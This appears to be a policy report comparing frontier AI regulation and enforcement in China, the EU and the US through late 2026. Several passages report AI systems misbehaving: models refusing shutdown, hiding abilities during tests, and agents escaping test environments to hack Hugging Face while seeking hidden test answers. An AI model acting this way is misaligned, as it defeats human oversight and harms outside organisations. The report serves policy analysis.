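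The official report gives no total for fines and doesn't name any company that the CAC punished, though it names Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others as examples of good practice. Companies therefore can't use it to estimate an expected sanction, but they can see that the most likely penalty for an unfiled app is removal. Removal would usually cost a chatbot company far more than the 100,000 yuan fine in the 2023 draft.

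App stores do some of this enforcement. Huawei's app store now checks whether a generative AI app has filed and labels its content. A small developer that fails this check might be kept out of the store without ever hearing from the CAC.

The second phase was to target false information, impersonation, violent and vulgar content, harm to children, and the use of AI to run fake accounts. As in the first phase, most of these problems concern content and consumers.

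### Severe risks and the missing AI law

The most capable models could also cause a different kind of harm, for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks or by escaping human control. Chinese officials discuss these dangers in some detail, but mostly in documents that do not bind companies.

The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* describes the first version, from 2024, as non-binding guidance. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the second version, from 2025, put more emphasis on the misuse of open-source models and on loss of control, alongside the Communist Party's usual concern with content.

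TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's first principle is "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety". Under it, the committee wants regulators to leave room for mistakes by letting companies try new products in supervised "sandboxes", but to act promptly on risks to the public, national security or human survival. The fifth principle is about preventing loss of control.

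The committee cites reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It also warns that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can predict or control. It calls for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks, but describes promoting AI innovation as the "first priority".

Companies have much firmer duties on content than on testing for dangerous behavior. If a chatbot gives politically unacceptable answers, officials can keep it offline until the company fixes the problem. The 2023 measures contain no comparable requirement to test whether a model resists shutdown or can attack computer networks. They also don't apply to models a company uses only internally, however capable. The amended Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but it mainly commits the state to supporting research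 and strengthening safety supervision, and sets no specific tests for developers.

Zhang Linghan presents this as a strength, because Chinese rules respond to "concrete and observable risks" and not to hypothetical ones. That approach works reasonably well for fake videos, since regulators can see the early cases and correct the rules, but it is poorly suited to a disaster that might give little warning. The filing system could help, because officials already have access to public models before launch and could add tests for dangerous abilities. Bit Wise's sources all expected content security to be central to the existing tests.

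China still had no general AI law in April 2026, when Zhang Linghan described the move towards a more comprehensive legal framework as unfinished. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had proposed a model law by 2023. Sun and Zeng noted that the proposal did not appear limited to services for the public, so a law based on it could also cover the internal models that the 2023 measures exempt.

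## The European Union's AI Act and frontier models

The European Union's AI Act sets out in law the duties of developers of the most capable models, but lets them decide when a model is ready for release. In China, by contrast, officials test public chatbots before they go online, although the published rules don't spell this out. The EU Act entered into force in August 2024, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. In the weeks before that date, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations.

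### Where the Act is precautionary

The European Parliament and Council (2026) repeated the AI Act's original aims when they amended it in July 2026. The Act is meant to encourage the use of "human-centric and trustworthy AI" and support innovation, while giving people's health, safety and fundamental rights a high level of protection.

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, with duties meant to be proportionate to the danger. It bans a few practices, puts detailed duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and puts few or no duties on most other uses. General-purpose models don't fit a scheme that sorts AI by use, because people can use them for nearly anything. The Act therefore sets separate duties for these models, which are heavier for the most capable ones.

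According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations. Above 10<sup>25</sup>, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to substantiate the argument and so bears part of the burden of proof. The outcome affects only which duties apply, not whether the developer may sell the model.

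The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified crops invokes precaution in its first article, but the AI Act's first article doesn't mention it. For general-purpose models, precaution appears most clearly in the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice from 2025. In the chapter's introduction, signatories recognise that the precautionary principle is important for systemic risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. Only companies that sign the code make this commitment.

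### From a duty to a fine

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and secure the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, which include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

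If a company finds that its new model could help criminals break into a power station's computers, it has to assess the danger, add safeguards, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't need permission to release the model.

If the AI Office suspects that the company judged badly, it has three main powers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as escalating in sequence. The Office can first demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if an independent panel of scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including the source code. Finally, it can require the company to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can offer commitments to avoid this last step, and the Commission can make them binding, which would resemble an FTC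 consent order.

WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. If it earned a fifth of that turnover in the EU, losing the market for a year would cost it €4 billion in sales, more than six times the maximum fine. An order to withdraw a model could be a much heavier sanction than any fine, although the Commission might find it harder to use against a model that many European businesses rely on.

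A provider has to explain how it manages risk, but the Commission can fine it only after establishing that it breached its obligations intentionally or negligently.

### What signing the code changes

The code turns the Act's general wording into a procedure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, before releasing a model, signatories must write a safety framework that covers risk categories, safeguards, forecasts and the events that trigger a new evaluation. Before continuing with development or release, they must also decide whether the risks they have found are acceptable.

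Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta has not. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they comply. Christoph reports that the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells others to expect more, and more detailed, requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Signing therefore affects the expected sanction more than the legal obligations.

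This arrangement depends on companies describing their own conduct accurately. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories warn that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. American auditors made a similar complaint about field trials of genetically modified crops, where officials had accepted companies' promises without reviewing their containment plans.

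### Duties without fines, and duties postponed

The duties on general-purpose models began a year before the Commission could enforce them. Meanwhile, legislators postponed most of the duties on high-risk uses.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and new transparency rules |
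| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on alerts from its scientific panel during the year it lacked full powers. But at the end of that year, the Commission said that the panel had only "recently held its first meeting", so the panel can't have been much of a check for most of the period. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision in those months as very cooperative.

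The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties on 19 November 2025, in the same "Digital Omnibus" package that would loosen data protection law. The proposal linked the new dates to the readiness of technical standards, which companies need to work out how to comply. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set fixed dates instead. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone duties would have started, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

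The missing standards were a reasonable ground for delay, but a recruitment company that prepared on time spent money 16 months earlier than it had to and did worse than one that gambled on a delay. Neither company could have predicted the delay from the Act's principles. They couldn't have predicted it from a change of leadership either, because Ursula von der Leyen was the Commission's president both when it proposed the Act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay.

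The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause. The amendment kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models and added the two new bans. It also made the AI Office responsible for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, adding to the Office's work just as its new powers began.

### The AI Office's staff

Before those powers began, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that over 40 worked in its AI safety unit. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36 staff in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. On 31 July, the EU announced 38 additional staff, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds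 to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026).

The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all the new staff join the 40 or so in the safety unit, the total will be about half that. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

The AI Office's staff numbers look less small when compared with those of other regulators. The American agency that oversees trials of genetically modified crops has 62 biotechnology staff for more than 800 planted locations, while only a few companies make the most capable AI models. But each of those models is far harder to inspect than a crop trial. The AI Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some of them, including Anthropic's Mythos. Since August, the Office has been able to compel access, which may help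 it more than extra staff would.

### The agents that escaped

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped during an internal evaluation, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the hidden answers to their test. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

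The incidents involved loss of control and cyberattacks, two of the dangers that the Act's systemic-risk duties address. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But Commission officials said that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

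The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to send them. It sent them to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The copyright questions suggest that the requests were partly a routine check and not only a response to the hacks.

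The Commission's questions then became more specific. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November says the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

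On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation.

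### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents happened during tests, so Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply". He says an agent that escapes from a test hasn't been put into service, and that legislators never envisaged such escapes. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives his argument and the Commission's reply, both from a Euronews report.

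A Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. The exemption ends when a company markets a model or puts it to use, and its wording doesn't mention effects on outsiders. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company intended its agents to attack real organisations. Scannell's reading fits the text better for a model that nobody had yet put to use.

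Some of the models may already have been released. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes the OpenAI model as unreleased, but The Next Web says that two models took part, including the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption would not cover tests of it.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which predates the incidents, argues that the Act applies once a developer puts an AI system to work inside its own business, even if the system is not on sale. On this reading, models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research would stay exempt, but an agent that already helped the company's engineers build products would not. Apollo acknowledges that the question is open.

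The Commission may have an easier route than either of these. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other powerful models in the EU and must assess and reduce those models' risks. If the escapes revealed weak security or monitoring that also affected models on sale, the Commission could pursue that failure without deciding whether the Act covers the tests themselves. Bloomberg's sources suggested the bolder argument that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

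Judges may have to settle the matter. In the 2018 gene-editing case, the EU's Court of Justice read an exemption narrowly because the directive was based on the precautionary principle. The Commission could ask for the same approach under the AI Act, but its clearest statement of precaution is in a code that companies sign voluntarily, so the judges would have less to rely on. They could still cite the Act's promise of a high level of protection.

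If the companies win, there would be a serious gap in incident reporting. Küsters points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, but developers necessarily run their most demanding tests before release. He notes that aviation authorities avoid this problem because independent accident investigators also cover test flights. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report accidents during testing. Otherwise, the public may learn of the next escape only if the company chooses to disclose it.

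### Four months of enforcement

The Commission has acted quickly so far. It sent formal questions within a month of gaining its powers, and Bloomberg reported plans for formal investigations about four months after the Act allowed them. By comparison, the FTC announced an investigation of Facebook more than five years after the company's first alleged breach of an FTC order. The Commission handles frontier-model cases itself, whereas enforcement of EU data protection law has often depended on which national authority led a case.

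A regulator that opens cases quickly may still finish them slowly or impose light penalties. Christoph compares the AI Act to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of that law's duties taking effect, but none led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office could also come to resemble the "benign big guns" that Braithwaite found in Australia, regulators with formidable powers that they almost never use. Nobody can calculate a sanction rate yet, because the Commission has not announced any breach or fine under its new powers over general-purpose models.

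The hacks also make it hard to tell what caused the Commission's activity. Legislators set the starting date for its powers in 2024, so the incidents did not create them. The August requests might have gone out anyway, but the planned investigations are clearly a response to the escapes. Without the escapes, the Commission might have spent the autumn reviewing paperwork. The Euronews headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) is accurate, but the case tests how the Commission responds to a scandal, not how closely it supervises companies in an ordinary year.

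A purely symbolic account already looks unlikely, since new staff and compulsory questions followed the announcements. That account fitted the year without enforcement powers much better. The binding default account predicts the form of enforcement reasonably well. Because the Act lets developers release models without approval, the Commission has to investigate after something goes wrong, and its first big cases began that way.

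Politics may still affect the outcome. McNeil notes that recent European fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump, and both companies facing investigation are American. The FTC has also demanded information from the two firms, which could make it harder for Washington to portray the European questions as an attack on American business.

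## Frontier AI in the United States

The United States has no federal statute that sets safety duties for frontier AI models, whereas the EU's AI Act sets them out in detail. California and New York have passed frontier AI laws of their own. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has promised light AI regulation, as the Clinton White House did for the internet in 1997. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's models, and the company took both offline worldwide.

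### Federal statements, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers had to describe the training, their protections against theft, and the results of safety tests, but they didn't need approval to release a model. Commerce proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

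Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes, and this ended the reporting duty. Three days later he told agencies to identify and undo any measures taken under the order that hindered AI.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for less red tape but did not itself change any developer's legal duties. According to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump signed three executive orders alongside it. One, against "woke AI" in government, affects the terms on which federal agencies buy language models, so it can bind a company only through a contract.

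In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws. The order (Federal Register, 2025) argues that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and that 50 sets of state rules would burden start-ups in particular. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to obey those laws unless a court or Congress intervened. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law, but that law concerns algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic risk.

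### A voluntary review and a compulsory licence

Federal policy changed in 2026, after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, still condemns "overly burdensome regulation" but sets up a review of new models:

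1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Participation is voluntary, and the order adds that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing.

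Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos or Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

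The letter did not strictly contradict the order, because Lutnick relied on export control law and the order's disclaimer covered only its own review process. But a company that read the disclaimer as a promise not to require licenses for models would have been proved wrong within two weeks.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also said in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. One rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but his letter covered every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers sued.

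The government's reasons were also hard to assess. A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. The government did not publish the letter at the time, so other developers could not tell exactly what to fix, just as Chinese companies could not after the Didi case.

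On 26 June, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. The same day, OpenAI said it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved. The company said this should not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

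The informal controls lasted longer. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in mid-July that the administration was still dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This resembles prior approval, though no law requires it, much like the filing system Chinese officials use to hold back public chatbots.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, describes the system there as "soft compliance", because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

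After AI agents escaped from test environments that summer, the White House reached an agreement in September with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

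The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

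| Date | Federal action | Effect on frontier developers' legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Created a duty to report on the largest models |
| January 2025 | Revocation | Removed that duty |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | None directly |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | None directly |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on AI and security | None, since the review is voluntary |
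| 12 June 2026 | Letter to Anthropic | Required a licence for foreign users until 30 June |
| September 2026 | Accord with six companies | None, since the pledges are voluntary |

The only action in the table that imposed a new duty after January 2025 was a private letter to one company.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's law.

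| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | The same |
| Companies with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Largely the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
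| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |

Under SB 53, a company's framework must explain how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The company must then follow the framework. The FTC also holds companies to their promises, but California requires the company to make the promise and can penalise the first breach.

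California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of models they use internally and, normally, to send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. China's rules on generative AI do not cover internal use, and how far the EU's AI Act covers it is disputed.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is much narrower. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it under SB 53 unless the agents had also deceived the company in this way.

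The penalties are also low. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3%. Unlike the EU's percentage, the American one shrinks as the company grows. A prosecutor could seek penalties for several violations, but a single penalty would have little effect on the companies that make the most capable models.

Nearly a year after SB 53 took effect, no penalty under it has been widely reported. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of its framework. The dispute shows a weakness in the law, which gives prosecutors less to enforce when a company's framework is vague. New York cannot penalise anyone until 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*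 notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill.

### The FTC and AI products

The FTC has mainly treated AI products as subject to the same kinds of deception it already pursued elsewhere. In September 2024 it announced five cases together. In one of them, DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service matched a human lawyer.

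Rytr sold a writing tool that could turn a few words into a detailed customer review. The FTC alleged that the tool helped people post fake reviews, and its order banned the company from selling any review-writing service. The commissioners approved the case three to two. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented, objected to treating a tool as illegal because somebody might use it for fraud.

Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. The AI Action Plan then called for an FTC review of past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and that December the agency cited the plan when it set the Rytr order aside. The plan may have prompted the review, but Ferguson had taken much the same view in his dissent 15 months earlier. As in the SEC's 2025 reversal on crypto, a written dissent was a good predictor of what the agency would do once the dissenter gained control.

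The FTC kept bringing simpler cases. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was only 53% accurate in a test. That September it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. In 2026 it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The promise of light regulation apparently narrowed the FTC's legal theories without ending its supervision of AI companies.

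### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has also used its position as a customer to put pressure on an AI company. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. After talks failed, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to The Hill.

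Courts have reached different results on two parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, which rests on a different law, by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

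The designation is not safety enforcement in the sense used for the FTC or the AI Office, although the majority's reasoning concerns security. The Pentagon objected to limits Anthropic wanted to place on its own product, and did not accuse the company of breaching a duty to protect the public. Anthropic could presumably have avoided the designation by dropping those limits. Counting the case as a sanction for unsafe AI would therefore make American safety enforcement look stricter than it is.

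The designation still matters to a company trying to predict how the government will treat it, because a government that favours light rules can be a demanding customer. Losing federal business could cost a developer far more than SB 53's maximum penalty. Just Security reports speculation that the dispute also explains why Commerce singled out Anthropic in June. The restrictions on OpenAI's model two weeks later weaken that theory, although OpenAI faced a request rather than a licence requirement.

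### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major frontier AI proposals before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
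|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Main duty | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Meet government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
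| Distinctive power | Blocking dangerous models without a general licence | Withholding a licence | Limiting how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of prior approval. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Developers might even prefer the statute, because they could read the criteria in advance and would have firmer grounds to challenge a refusal.

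The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would cover more than release decisions. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which is when the agents escaped in July. The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

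The FRONTIER Act would leave companies the most freedom to decide what counts as safe. Its July version had support from both parties, with Republican Jay Obernolte as a co-sponsor. Another supporter, quoted by his office, praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to 50 different state regimes (Rep. Obernolte's office). The December version would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. The SAFE AI Act, with one Republican backer, is now the only bipartisan proposal of the three.

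### Waiting or legislating

Supporters of waiting can argue that nobody yet knows what a good law would require. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, questioned whether an earlier federal draft correctly distinguished developing AI from deploying it, and whether transparency was enough to control frontier risks. A rule that targets the wrong thing can last for decades, like the 1987 plant-pest test for modified crops. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations could become just as arbitrary if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

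The informal approach has also been fast. Officials were vetting OpenAI's customers less than four weeks after the June order, while most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for a year and a half.

But this speed depended on officials who could restrict a model without publishing their criteria. Just Security warns that Commerce may be left with only one-off private directives unless the government considers broader safety rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had bet on Trump's laissez-faire approach and was now struggling to respond, with some companies longing for Biden-style regulation. Before the August meeting on the framework, five Democratic senators asked the White House to replace its changing instructions with clear rules. LawAI, a legal think tank, wants Congress to act as soon as possible.

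The June letter is good evidence that a government without a tailored law may use one that doesn't fit well. Even Rep. Lieu's office, which supports stricter rules, says Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. The letter came before the July hacks, after a reported weakness but no known disaster, so a company can't assume the government will wait until somebody gets hurt before acting.

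It is less clear that waiting has led to harsher legislation. Concern grew after the incidents. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, and that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring a way to shut down AI systems. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) describes another set of bipartisan talks in the Senate, prompted largely by a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. The December proposals are stricter than July's, but the Democrats won the midterm elections in between, which could explain part of the change.

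A delayed reversal fits the administration's conduct better than a change of leadership does, because Trump was president both when he revoked the reporting duty and when Lutnick sent the letter. The administration then returned to voluntary arrangements within three weeks. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described Trump as opposed to regulation. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but supporters of these bills would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.
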